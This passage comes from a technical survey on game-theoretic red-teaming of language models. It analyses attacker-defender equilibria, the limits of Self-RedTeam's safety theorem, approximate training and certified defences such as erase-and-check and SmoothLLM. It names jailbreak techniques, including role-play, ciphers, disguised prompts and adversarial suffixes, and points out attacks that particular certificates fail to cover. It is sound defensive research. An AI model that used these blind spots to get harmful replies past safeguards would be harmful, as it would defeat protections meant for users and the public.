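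Now suppose the defender commits first to its whole rule. It can still choose each reply separately, so it assigns the best reply to every prompt, and the attacker chooses the same prompt as before. The order makes no difference, whatever the rewards are. An unrestricted defender that sees the prompt therefore trivially meets the counterpart of Isaacs's condition, and the game has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

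In the earlier game of role-play and ciphers, such a defender would recognise and resist each trick. Role-play would succeed 10% of the time and ciphers 20%, so the attacker would use ciphers and the value would be 20%. The earlier value was 30% because the defender could resist only one trick at a time.

The same argument covers a conversation of limited length if one works backwards from the last turn. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking this way, with the defender committing first in each round. The defender's loss is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for every other outcome. Later turns matter in the paper's example because steering a suspicious role-play towards a safer topic avoids immediate harm but gives the attacker an opening for a follow-up question.

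Han and Zhu consider the full equilibrium intractable because the space of prompts is unlimited. They substitute a local test, which samples variations on the current conversation and checks that their average success is at most ε. This average can be low even when some variations work, since one success in 200 gives only 0.5%. Their payoffs also don't reward usefulness, so a defender that blocks everything plays optimally.

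The trivial equilibrium depends on two assumptions that are false for real defenders: that the defender can change its reply to one prompt without changing its reply to any other, and that the prompt contains everything that affects the reward.

### Limited networks and mixed strategies

A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to resist ciphers can change how it handles role-play. There may be no single network that gives the best reply to every prompt. The attacker can then exploit whatever the chosen network does badly, and it matters again which side commits first.

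The game has a value in mixed strategies under weak conditions. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a zero-sum game has such a value if the payoff is continuous and both strategy sets are compact. For network parameters, compact means closed and bounded, and developers can bound the parameters. The payoff is continuous if the model samples its replies, because a small change in the parameters makes a small change in each reply's probability. It isn't continuous if the model always picks the most likely next token, because a tiny change can switch the whole reply. But computers store parameters with finite precision, so there are finitely many networks of a given size, and John von Neumann's 1928 theorem for finite games still applies.

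The equilibrium from these theorems is a probability distribution over whole networks. To implement it, a developer would have to keep a collection of defenders and draw one at random for each conversation, but in practice developers train and release only one.

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) examines when a single pair of networks is enough. It starts from the fact that many games look complicated only when written in terms of parameters. Red-teaming is one of these games. Its expected reward is linear in the attacker's probabilities for prompts and in the defender's probabilities for replies, even though both sets of probabilities depend on the parameters in a complicated way.

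The proof has three steps. First, the game has a value if the players may use any mixture of networks. Second, some finite mixture comes within ε of that value, although it may have to be large. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound on its size is about 1,600 networks per parameter of the opponent, times a logarithmic factor. Third, one large network can imitate a mixture of small ones by containing them all and using part of its random input to choose one.

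The theorem gives a pair of large networks in which neither player can lose more than about ε to any sufficiently small opponent. The permitted size of the opponent grows only with ε times the square root of the large network's size, divided by a slowly growing factor. For a network with 8 billion parameters and ε = 0.05, the theorem would cover opponents with at most about 4,500 parameters if the constant in the bound were 1, but someone attacking a released model can use a network at least as large as the defender.

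Gidel and colleagues prove this for simple feed-forward networks that take a single random number as input, which are very different from a language model reading a prompt. They also trained two small networks, each with 16 random inputs, to play a game in which two commanders divide their troops among three battlefields. The networks learned to avoid splitting their troops evenly or sending them all to one battlefield, both of which are easy to beat. Larger inputs may therefore be less of an obstacle in practice than in the proof.

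### When harmful and benign prompts look the same

Suppose an attacker can disguise prompts so well that the defender can't tell a harmful one from a benign one. The table gives the defender's reward.

| | Defender complies | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | −2 | +2 |
| **Benign prompt** | +2 | 0 |

These numbers come from the two main reward terms in Self-RedTeam, the training loop of Liu and colleagues, assuming each term has a weight of 1. A model that complies with a harmful prompt loses one point for the harmful reply and another for failing to refuse. A model that refuses a benign prompt gains one point for a harmless reply and loses one for the needless refusal.

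No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender complies, the attacker sends harmful prompts, so the defender does better by refusing. The attacker then switches to benign prompts, and the defender does better by complying.

In the mixed equilibrium, the defender complies with probability q, chosen so that harmful and benign prompts give it the same average reward. A harmful prompt gives 2 − 4q and a benign one gives 2q, so q is 1/3 and the value of the game is 2/3. The attacker sends a harmful prompt one time in three, and the defender answers a third of the harmful prompts it receives. If it complied less often, the attacker could lower the defender's reward by sending more benign prompts.

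The outcome changes if the attacker can't choose the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. When half the prompts are harmful, complying earns 0 on average and refusing earns 1, so the defender should refuse everything. Self-RedTeam's seeds largely fix the mix in this way, but half of them reach the defender without rewriting, and those are easier to tell apart. The example applies only to prompts whose disguise works completely.

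Other weights give a similar result. If r_harm is the weight on harmful replies and r_refusal the weight on correct refusals, the equilibrium defender complies with probability r_refusal / (r_harm + 2r_refusal). *MAGIC* uses weights of 1 and 0.5, which would give a probability of one in four. A heavier penalty on harm lowers this probability, but it stays above zero as long as needless refusals carry some penalty. With a fixed half-and-half mix, refusing everything remains best whatever the two weights are.

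### Self-RedTeam's safety theorem

In the simpler, idealised game that Liu and colleagues analyse, the judge gives −1 to an unsafe reply, between 0 and 1 to a safe one, and exactly 0 to a refusal. They prove that if the attacker and defender are at an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe (Theorem 1).

An equilibrium defender never gives an unsafe reply, which we can prove by contradiction. Suppose it gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that always sends this prompt would give the defender a reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well for itself, so the defender's reward at equilibrium must also be −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by changing its strategy, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

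The theorem covers even prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because the attacker could switch to them at any time. A training set of known attacks provides no comparable guarantee for prompts outside it.

The proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their replies. For a defender that samples, the same reasoning shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. Let s be the reward for a safe reply and p the probability of an unsafe one. Then

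(1 − p)s − p ≥ 0, so p ≤ s / (1 + s)

If a safe and helpful reply earns 1, the defender may give an unsafe reply up to half the time. If it earns 0.1, the limit is about 9%. The limit falls to zero only when safe replies earn nothing.

An equilibrium can reach this limit. Suppose the attacker always requests a weapon design, and the defender gives the best reply, a refusal worth 0. If asked a certain harmless chemistry question, which the attacker never sends, the defender would give a helpful reply worth 1 or an unsafe reply worth −1, with equal probability. Those replies also average 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that question, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a question the attacker never sends. This is therefore an equilibrium, yet an ordinary user who asks the question has an even chance of getting an unsafe reply.

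The guarantee also depends on the value of a refusal. If the defender's replies are fixed, the proof works as long as refusing is always better than an unsafe reply, so the value needn't be 0. If the defender samples its replies, any penalty on refusals weakens the guarantee. When that penalty can be as large as c, the limit on p rises to (s + c) / (1 + s), which is 75% when s = 1 and c = 0.5. A developer may still want c above zero, because penalties for needless refusals keep a defender useful.

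The theorem also covers only the judge's scores. If the judge scores a harmful reply to a prompt above every safe one, the best response is harmful, and perfect play produces harm on that prompt.

Even with a perfect judge, the theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one. Liu and colleagues state this in their appendix, but their main text calls a fully secure model the theoretical endpoint of their procedure. Alternating training can fail even in the linear game, where the equilibrium is known to exist, so the existence of a safe endpoint is weak evidence that training will reach it. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), a coauthor of the paper, makes the guarantee conditional on convergence, but the talk's written summary omits this condition.

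### Adding constraints to the game

The theorem assumes a purely zero-sum game, but Self-RedTeam's additional rewards for format and intent break that assumption. Liu and colleagues argue that these rewards can be treated as constraints on the players' strategies. The attacker must remain able to produce benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign queries. The safety reward is still zero-sum under these constraints, so they conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim" against any permitted attacker. Training replaces the constraints with penalties of weight λ. The penalised game approaches the constrained one as λ goes to infinity, and they cite standard results that bound the error when λ is finite but sufficiently large.

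The reply explains the role of the extra rewards, but the original proof no longer works as written. The proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rules forbid. It also relies on an attacker that always sends the same prompt, which may break the rule about benign prompts.

A different comparison fixes the proof when half the prompts are harmful. Let B be the defender's average reward on the benign half. If the defender answered some harmful prompt unsafely, the attacker could use that prompt for the entire harmful half and limit the defender's total reward to (B − 1)/2. The defender could get B/2, which is more, by refusing all harmful prompts and keeping its other replies unchanged. So at equilibrium, the defender must reply safely to every harmful prompt.

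Unlike the original, this version requires that the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. If a harmful prompt is indistinguishable from a benign one, the defender can't refuse the first without also refusing the second. The constrained theorem therefore doesn't cover the prompts that a skilled attacker would most like to find.

### Equilibrium after every prompt

*MAGIC* uses a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The defender therefore cannot give an unsafe reply to the chemistry question in the earlier example, because that reply is worth −1 and a helpful one is worth 1.

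The proof considers each prompt separately. If the defender gave some probability to a reply with less than the highest available reward, it could raise its expected reward by moving that probability to the best reply. At equilibrium, every reply it might give must therefore earn the maximum. A refusal earns at least 0, so the maximum is at least 0, and every such reply is safe. This closes the gap that sampling leaves in Theorem 1.

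This proof does not depend on the attacker. If refusing is always an option and the judge is right, a defender that gives its best reply to every prompt is safe whether or not anyone attacks it. The theorem assumes the behaviour that training is supposed to produce. In practice, the attacker is needed to find the prompts where the defender's reply is not yet the best one.

Ordinary language models never meet the condition exactly, because they convert scores into probabilities that can be extremely small but not zero. Sampling from the full distribution therefore always leaves some chance of an unsafe reply. *MAGIC* calls the exact equilibrium generally intractable and approximates it by alternating training.

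### Safe defenders that refuse everything

Even an exact equilibrium may be useless to the model's users. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes two very different equilibria under the assumptions of Theorem 1.

In one equilibrium, the defender always refuses. Every refusal earns 0, so the attacker cannot lower the reward by changing its prompts. The defender has no reason to change either if the attacker sends only prompts on which every other reply earns 0 or less on average. La Malfa and colleagues obtain such an attacker by keeping it close to a reference attacker that concentrates on these prompts.

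In the other equilibrium, the defender acts as an oracle, giving the best possible reply to every prompt. It refuses malicious requests and helps fully with everything else. The attacker's best response is to send malicious requests, and the reward is again 0.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoff, so a developer can't tell from the equilibrium reward which of these defenders training has produced. The unsafe rate doesn't help either, since it is zero for both. The defenders differ only on benign prompts, which neither attacker sends. Subgame perfection would rule out the defender that always refuses, because a helpful reply to a benign prompt earns more than a refusal.

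Fixed benign seeds affect whether always refusing is an equilibrium, although La Malfa and colleagues leave them out and say that this loses no generality. With equal weights, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 on a half-and-half mix of harmful and benign prompts, whereas one that can tell them apart averages 2, so always refusing is not an equilibrium. It becomes the best strategy again when the attacker's disguises are perfect, as in the earlier example. The seeds therefore protect against this useless equilibrium only to the extent that the defender can recognise them.

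### KL penalties and games that are not zero-sum

AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses a game that is not zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so gibberish benefits neither player.

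The KL penalties on both players give AdvGame a unique equilibrium. For each prompt, the defender's average reward minus its penalty curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak:

equilibrium probability of a reply ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Once the defender's replies are settled, the attacker has a problem of the same kind, again with a single solution.

Under the formula, the equilibrium defender's odds of giving an unsafe reply are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(−ΔR/β), where ΔR is the reward for a safe reply minus the reward for an unsafe one. This factor is never zero. If the reference model replies unsafely 20% of the time and ΔR is 1, the defender does so about 3% of the time with β = 0.5 and about once in 88,000 replies with β = 0.1.

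That protection depends on the prompt. If an attacker finds a prompt to which the reference model is a million times more likely to reply unsafely than safely, the equilibrium defender still replies unsafely about 98% of the time, even with β = 0.1. The penalty that makes the equilibrium unique also preserves the reference model's worst weaknesses. The attacker's own penalty keeps its prompts close to readable text, so the method mainly searches for attacks in natural language.

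The uniqueness argument also relies on information that the defender won't have in use. The reward in the formula depends on the original seed and on whether that seed was harmful, so the equilibrium defender can use both in choosing its reply. The trained defender receives only the rewritten prompt and has to infer both from it. The right inference depends on how often the attacker turns harmful and benign seeds into that prompt, so the defender's best reply depends on the attacker's strategy, and the two problems can no longer be solved separately. An equilibrium may still exist, but this argument doesn't show that it is unique.

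Leaving the zero-sum setting also weakens the guarantee. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value against every opponent. In other games, it is only a best response to one particular opponent, and an opponent with different aims may do far more damage. The ideal AdvGame defender avoids this problem because it gives the best reply to every prompt, but a limited network that does worse on some prompts to do better on others does not.

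### Hedging against a different opponent

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how fragile an ordinary equilibrium can be. Two controllers share a system whose error grows by 5% per step if neither acts. Each tries to minimize both its own effort and the error remaining at the end. At equilibrium, the error shrinks by about 2% per step for most of the run. If either controller's rule changes by 0.03 in the wrong direction, the error grows instead.

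Their remedy is to have each player prepare for an imaginary adversary that controls the other players' inputs. The adversary tries to do as much damage as possible, subject to a penalty of weight m for departing from what the others are expected to do. A very large m forces it to copy them, which gives the ordinary equilibrium. As m falls towards zero, the adversary becomes the unrestricted disturbance of robust control, provided there is also a direct penalty of weight s on its effort. Between these extremes, the two penalties combine into one that pulls the adversary towards a fraction m/(s + m) of the other players' input.

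In the example, one controller hedges with m = 1.2 and the other doesn't hedge. The error shrinks to about 46% of its previous size at each step, and the unhedged controller's rule would have to change by more than 0.53 before the error could grow.

Hedging also makes an equilibrium easier to find. When players' goals are not exact opposites, a linear game without a time limit may have several stationary equilibria or none. Velasevic and colleagues prove that if every player hedges strongly enough, there is exactly one equilibrium within a certain range of control rules, and this range grows as the hedging gets stronger. Repeated best responses converge to that equilibrium, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. Each response is a standard robust-control problem, which, as before, has a solution only when the direct penalty s is above a threshold.

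These theorems cover linear systems with quadratic costs, plus some convex problems in which the players fix all their inputs in advance. They don't extend to language models, but the idea has a natural counterpart in red-teaming. The defender could train against an imaginary attacker that departs from the trained one at a price of m per unit of KL divergence. The highest score that this attacker can reach, after paying the price, is

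m × ln(average of exp(harm / m))

where the average is over the trained attacker's prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do. The ordinary average harm is 0.1%, but with m = 0.1 the formula gives 0.31, so the defender has a strong reason to fix that prompt. If the trained attacker sends the same prompt only once in a trillion attempts, the score is practically zero, and the defender has almost no incentive to fix it.

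## What survives when best responses are only approximate

Training stops before either player reaches an exact best response. The attacker falls short by ε_A and the defender by ε_D. The exact safety theorem no longer applies, but a weaker version does, and its bound depends only on these two gaps.

### The approximate safety theorem

The argument that Liu and colleagues use for an exact equilibrium extends to approximate play. As before, an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0 and any other safe reply earns between 0 and 1. Let V be the defender's average reward against the current attacker. The gaps are

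ε_D = (highest average reward of any defender against this attacker) − V

ε_A = V − (lowest average reward that any attacker could force on this defender)

A defender that refuses everything earns 0, so the best defender earns at least 0. The current defender is within ε_D of the best, so V ≥ −ε_D.

Now pick any prompt x, and let r(x) be the defender's average reward on it. An attacker that always sends x would hold the defender to r(x). No attacker can push the reward below V − ε_A, so r(x) ≥ V − ε_A. Putting the two inequalities together gives

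r(x) ≥ −(ε_A + ε_D) for every prompt x

If all safe replies earn 0, r(x) is minus the probability of an unsafe reply. That probability is therefore at most ε_A + ε_D. With gaps of 0.03 and 0.02, no prompt produces an unsafe reply more than 5% of the time.

This bound is the best possible without further assumptions. Suppose a defender replies unsafely to one prompt 2% of the time and to another 5% of the time, and the attacker sends only the first. The defender could gain 0.02 by refusing, and the attacker could gain 0.03 by switching prompts. The bound is then 5%, which is exactly the second prompt's rate of unsafe replies.

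The bound is looser if useful replies are rewarded. If safe replies to a prompt receive an average reward of s, the limit on the unsafe probability becomes (s + ε_A + ε_D) / (1 + s). With the same gaps, this is about 14% for s = 0.1 and 52.5% for s = 1. With exact best responses, the limits would still be 9% and 50%, so most of the bound's weakness comes from rewarding helpfulness rather than from imperfect training.

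Mixing in harmless prompts also raises the limit. If half the prompts are harmful and the defender can tell which, each player's choices on harmful prompts affect only half the average reward. A gap of 0.03 in the overall average can then mean a gap of 0.06 on the harmful half. The limit therefore doubles to 2(ε_A + ε_D), or 10% in the example.

All these limits are for one attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give a better than even chance. Keeping the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a rate of at most about one in 100,000 per attempt. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than this.

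### Why the attacker's gap is hard to measure

A developer can estimate V by sampling. When safe replies earn nothing, −V is the unsafe rate against the current attacker. Call this rate m. The definition of ε_A then gives an exact relation:

highest unsafe rate on any prompt = m + ε_A

In the game of role-play and ciphers, for example, the measured rate was 10% and the gap was 30 points, so the true worst case was 40%.

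The defender's gap drops out because m already includes its effect. It is also easier to estimate than the attacker's, because a developer can freeze the attacker, continue training the defender and measure how much the reward improves. The best possible score is also known, since no defender can do better than zero unsafe replies, and refusing everything achieves that.

The only known upper bound on the unsafe rate an attacker can achieve is 100%. If a developer freezes the defender and trains a stronger attacker, and the unsafe rate rises from 2% to 12%, the original attacker's ε_A was at least 10 percentage points. If the rate doesn't rise, ε_A could still be large, because the new attacker may have missed the same prompts as the old one. Measuring ε_A exactly would require the best possible attacker, which nobody has, so every learned attacker gives only a lower bound on the worst-case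 harm.

Liu and colleagues report that their defender's rate of harmless replies settles near 100% during training, and suggest that training is approaching the safe equilibrium. The high rate shows that m is small for their own attacker, but it does not limit ε_A. Their improvements on separate safety benchmarks are better evidence, since those prompts come from sources other than that attacker.

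Even m is uncertain when the developer sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 samples without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the judge catches only 80% of unsafe replies, the limit rises to about 3.75/n.

The 3/n rule holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose the attacker sends a certain prompt once in a million attempts, and the defender always answers it unsafely. A test of 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9% of the time, but someone who knows the prompt succeeds on every attempt. More samples from the same attacker make the estimate of m more precise but do not change ε_A.

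### Lower and upper bounds in control engineering

Control engineers have the same difficulty when a machine contains several uncertain parts, but they can often bound the answer from above and below. Their measure is the structured singular value, μ. In its simplest form, it is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest set of errors that makes the system unstable, so a larger μ means a more fragile system.

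In a loop with two uncertain parts, a signal grows tenfold on its way from the first part to the second and shrinks to a tenth on the way back. Each part also multiplies the signal by an unknown error, δ₁ or δ₂. A full trip round the loop therefore multiplies the signal by 10 × 0.1 × δ₁ × δ₂ = δ₁δ₂. The loop has a μ of 1 and stays stable as long as both errors are smaller than 1.

A cruder test uses only the largest gain, which is 10, and ignores that the errors act on separate parts. It guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. The engineer can improve this by measuring the enlarged signal in units ten times as big. Both legs of the loop then have a gain of 1, and the same test guarantees stability for errors up to 1. Changing the units doesn't change the machine, so the guarantee is valid. Engineers call this D-scaling, and every choice of units gives an upper bound on μ.

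Searching for bad errors gives lower bounds on μ. In this loop, a search that finds two errors of size 1 that together cause instability shows that μ is at least 1. This matches the upper bound, so μ is exactly 1. But a search that varies one error while holding the other at zero will never find instability, and its lower bound stays at 0. Testing attack techniques one at a time has the same weakness when two techniques work only in combination.

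Keivan and colleagues describe computing μ exactly for realistic systems as a fundamentally difficult non-convex problem, so engineers usually use the D-scaling bound instead. If the errors can vary over time, the best fixed scaling gives the exact answer. Engineers can also use the bound to design a controller, alternating between improving the controller for a given scaling and improving the scaling for the new controller. Each step is a convex problem, but the alternation may miss the overall optimum.

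Because the engineer lowers an upper bound on the worst case at each step, the final controller has a worst-case guarantee. Red-teaming also searches for worst cases, but it has no general counterpart to D-scaling, which provides that bound. The developer lowers the harm found by the current attacker, and the true worst case may not fall with it.

### Double oracle with approximate responses

Players who respond only to each other's latest strategy can cycle forever, as they did in the role-play and cipher game. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, prevents this by keeping every earlier strategy. Each player starts with a small set of strategies. The algorithm finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those sets, then computes each player's best response, drawn from the full game, to the other's equilibrium strategy. It adds these responses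 to the sets and repeats until none are new.

In the role-play and cipher game, suppose the attacker starts with role-play and the defender starts by resisting it, so attacks succeed 10% of the time. The attacker's best response is the cipher, which succeeds 40% of the time, and the defender can't lower the 10% rate against role-play. The value of the game therefore lies between 10% and 40%. Once ciphers are added, the attacker uses only ciphers in the restricted equilibrium. The defender's best response lowers the success rate to 20%, so the value lies between 20% and 40%. Once the defender has both options, the restricted game is the full game, and the algorithm stops with a value of 30%.

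A lemma in *Online Double Oracle* (2021) shows that if each response is within ε of the best, the algorithm ends at a pair of mixed strategies where neither player can gain more than ε by switching. The safety theorem then gives ε_A + ε_D ≤ 2ε. If ε = 0.02 and safe replies are worth nothing, the unsafe rate is at most 4% on every prompt.

The lemma assumes a bound on the attacker's error, but a developer can't measure that error. In the example, an attacker limited to role-play would add nothing in the first round, so the algorithm would stop and report 10%. A training run that stops finding new attacks may therefore have reached an approximate equilibrium, or its attacker may be weak.

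Other results extend the guarantee to infinite games. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that, if the responses are exact, the algorithm reaches an ε-equilibrium in finitely many rounds for any ε above zero. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) allows responses with error ε and shows that its algorithm gets within a constant multiple of ε of equilibrium in games where the paper's bound on the number of responses is finite.

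*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the algorithm's number of rounds, though finite, can grow exponentially with the size of the game. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015) gives a different algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium in time proportional to √N/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of strategies. Without best responses, the time would grow with N itself. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10³²⁰ possible 64-token prompts, so if each prompt is a strategy, even √N is about 10¹⁶⁰. A practical guarantee would have to use some structure in the game that these general results don't use.

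Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replace exact best responses with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles, trains each new policy against a mixture of the opponent's earlier ones. They warn that responses to equilibrium mixtures may not generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. Similarly, a defender could respond badly to any kind of prompt that the attackers in its training mixture never send. As a partial remedy, they give every earlier policy a minimum share of the mixture, which keeps old attacks in training but can't supply attacks that no policy has found.

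Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Game*, apply this approach to conversations between language models with about 3 billion parameters. They measure exploitability as the sum of what all players could gain by switching to their best responses, which in a two-player game is ε_A + ε_D. In units of their learned reward, it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds, which they interpret as a sign that the players reached an approximate equilibrium. But they also use reinforcement learning to find the best responses, so 0.8 includes only the gains that training found, and the true figure may be higher.

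### Gradient training against a nearly perfect attacker

Developers who release a single defender usually improve it by small gradient steps. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, analyse this kind of training when the attacker is always within ε of the best response to the current defender. Let φ be the defender's worst-case harm as a function of its parameters. After T steps, for a defender picked at random from the run,

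average squared slope of φ ≤ (a constant)/√T + 4ℓε

Here ℓ measures how quickly the slope of the payoff can change. Because φ can have kinks, the theorem uses the slope of a smoothed version. The first term disappears with longer training, but the second remains as long as the attacker is imperfect.

So if the attacker's error is limited, the theorem guarantees that training ends near a point where φ is almost flat, but φ may still be high there. Suppose the worst-case unsafe rate is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for a single parameter θ, so that ℓ is about 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the theorem's bound on the slope is about 0.06. This curve flattens out at both ends, so the slope is only about 0.01 at an unsafe rate of 99%, and a defender that almost always fails satisfies the guarantee.

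The attacker must also be near the global best response at every step, which is a strong assumption. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) shows that gradient ascent can achieve this when the attacker's problem has a single well-curved peak. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy then takes only a fixed number of extra steps. The attacker's problem in the linear game was similarly easy. With language models, the attacker may face many peaks, and gradient ascent can stop at a low one.

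Making the attacker learn much faster than the defender doesn't remove this difficulty. Jin and colleagues show that as the attacker's speed relative to the defender's grows, training's stable end points are, apart from degenerate cases, those where the attacker's strategy beats all nearby alternatives. But ε_A is measured against every attack, including those very different from the attacker's current strategy.

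### When small errors stay small

Control theory has stronger results for linear systems. Pang and Jiang study policy iteration, which repeatedly calculates the long-run cost of the current controller and uses the result to compute a better controller. They consider a controller with no opponent and assume that each calculation contains some error.

Near the optimum, an exact step shrinks the distance to the optimal solution by at least a factor σ, which is less than 1. If errors add at most e to the distance at each step, then after i steps

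distance ≤ σⁱ × (starting distance) + e/(1 − σ)

The first term shrinks toward zero, and the second is the sum of all past errors, each reduced by the steps that came after it. With e = 0.01, the final distance is at most 0.02 if σ = 0.5 and 0.1 if σ = 0.9. If σ were 1, the errors would add up without shrinking and could reach 1 after 100 steps.

The method must also start from a stabilising controller, because otherwise the long-run cost is infinite and there is nothing to improve on. If it starts far from the optimum, the first few steps must be accurate enough to reach the region where the shrinking applies. The permitted error therefore depends on the starting controller. The theorem proves that some positive error is allowed, but doesn't give its size.

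Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, extend this to the game between a controller and a disturbance. Their algorithm uses the same double loop as the one for the linear game, but the inner loop stops after a set number of passes. They prove that, for a given target accuracy, the same number of passes is enough for every controller whose worst-case cost is below a chosen level. Without such a bound, the inner loop might need more and more passes as training went on. If both loops run long enough, the controller gets as close to the equilibrium as desired. The controller must start out robustly stabilising, and Cui and colleagues note that inaccuracy in the inner loop could in principle push it out of the robust set.

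In the earlier worked example, the method can tolerate a crude inner loop. The equilibrium controller is K = −5.4957, with a worst-case cost of 33.97. If the inner loop makes only one pass, it evaluates the controller with no disturbance at all. Starting from K = −6.6, the outer loop still settles at about −5.47, where the worst-case cost is only 0.01 above the equilibrium value. The crude estimate is enough because the outer step corrects for the disturbance with a formula that uses the system's known equations.

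Larger errors in the controller itself do more harm. A controller at −5.40, which is 0.1 above the equilibrium value, has a worst-case cost of 34.1. At 0.5 above, the cost is about 41, and at 0.6 above, the controller is no longer robustly stabilising and the cost is infinite. In this example, an exact outer step from anywhere in the robust range lands between about −5.85 and −5.50, so errors of up to 0.5 per step cannot push the controller out of the robust range.

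Sun and Jia (2024), in *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic H∞ control problem with unknown dynamics*, prove similar results for a continuous-time game with random noise. They swap the loops, so the controller learns in the inner loop and the disturbance in the outer one. The inner loop has the same kind of error bound as Pang and Jiang's, with a term proportional to 1/(1 − σ). The algorithm must again start from a robust controller and a matrix that proves its robustness, much like the certificate in the bounded real lemma.

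In further tests that used simulated data instead of the system's equations, the learned cost matrix differed from the one computed from the equations by about 4% of its size for a system with two state variables. The difference was about 3% for two masses joined by a spring, a system with four state variables.

Language-model training has no proven counterpart to σ and no robust starting defender. The control theorems also allow only for small inaccuracies in a calculation that covers every disturbance. A red-teaming attacker may miss a whole family of attacks, such as ciphers, and none of these theorems covers that kind of error.

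### Certificates for learned systems

To get an upper bound, a developer has to prove something about attacks that nobody has tried. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, do this for smooth neural networks. They imagine an attacker that moves each training example z₀ to a new point z and pays γ times a cost c(z, z₀), such as half the squared distance. The attacker's best score on that example is

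φ(z₀) = max over z of [loss(z) − γ × c(z, z₀)]

Rearranging this, as with the KL penalty earlier, and averaging over the examples gives

average loss under attack ≤ average φ + γρ

for every attacker whose average cost is at most ρ. If the average φ is 0.04, γ is 2 and ρ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.06. A further term allows for the limited number of examples.

The bound is useful only if the developer can compute φ. When γ is larger than the maximum curvature of the loss, the expression in brackets has a single peak and gradient ascent provably approaches it, so the developer can prove that the attacker's gap is close to zero. This condition on γ plays the same role as the requirement in the linear game that the disturbance penalty R_w exceed C²P. With a smaller γ the inequality still holds, but gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak and understate φ, in which case the computed number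 is not a certificate.

A large γ heavily penalizes big changes, so the certificate is mainly informative about small ones. This makes it better suited to slight changes to an image than to changes to a prompt, where even one word can matter. Certified defences for language models therefore use other methods, each covering a particular class of attack.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defense against text added to a harmful request. It deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every version. If an attacker has appended no more tokens than the limit, one version is the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request.

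The certificate covers any appended text up to that length, including text nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover a reworded request, because deleting tokens won't restore wording that the filter would flag. Wider classes of attack also take many more checks to cover. Covering a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 20 extra checks, but covering up to three added tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes 166,750. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block about 19% of harmless prompts.

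*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and takes a majority vote over the replies. This works well against adversarial suffixes that fail when a few characters change. Its guarantee assumes this fragility, so it doesn't cover attacks written in ordinary language, where a few typing errors make little difference.

A certificate can cover every prompt if it bounds the probability of each reply. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) does this for assistants with a narrow purpose. A small guide model, trained only on text from the intended domain, assigns each reply a probability G without seeing the prompt. The system draws a reply from the main model and releases it only if the main model's probability for it is at most κ times G. Otherwise it draws again, and after T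 rejected draws it declines to answer. The probability of releasing any particular reply is therefore at most TκG, whatever the prompt.

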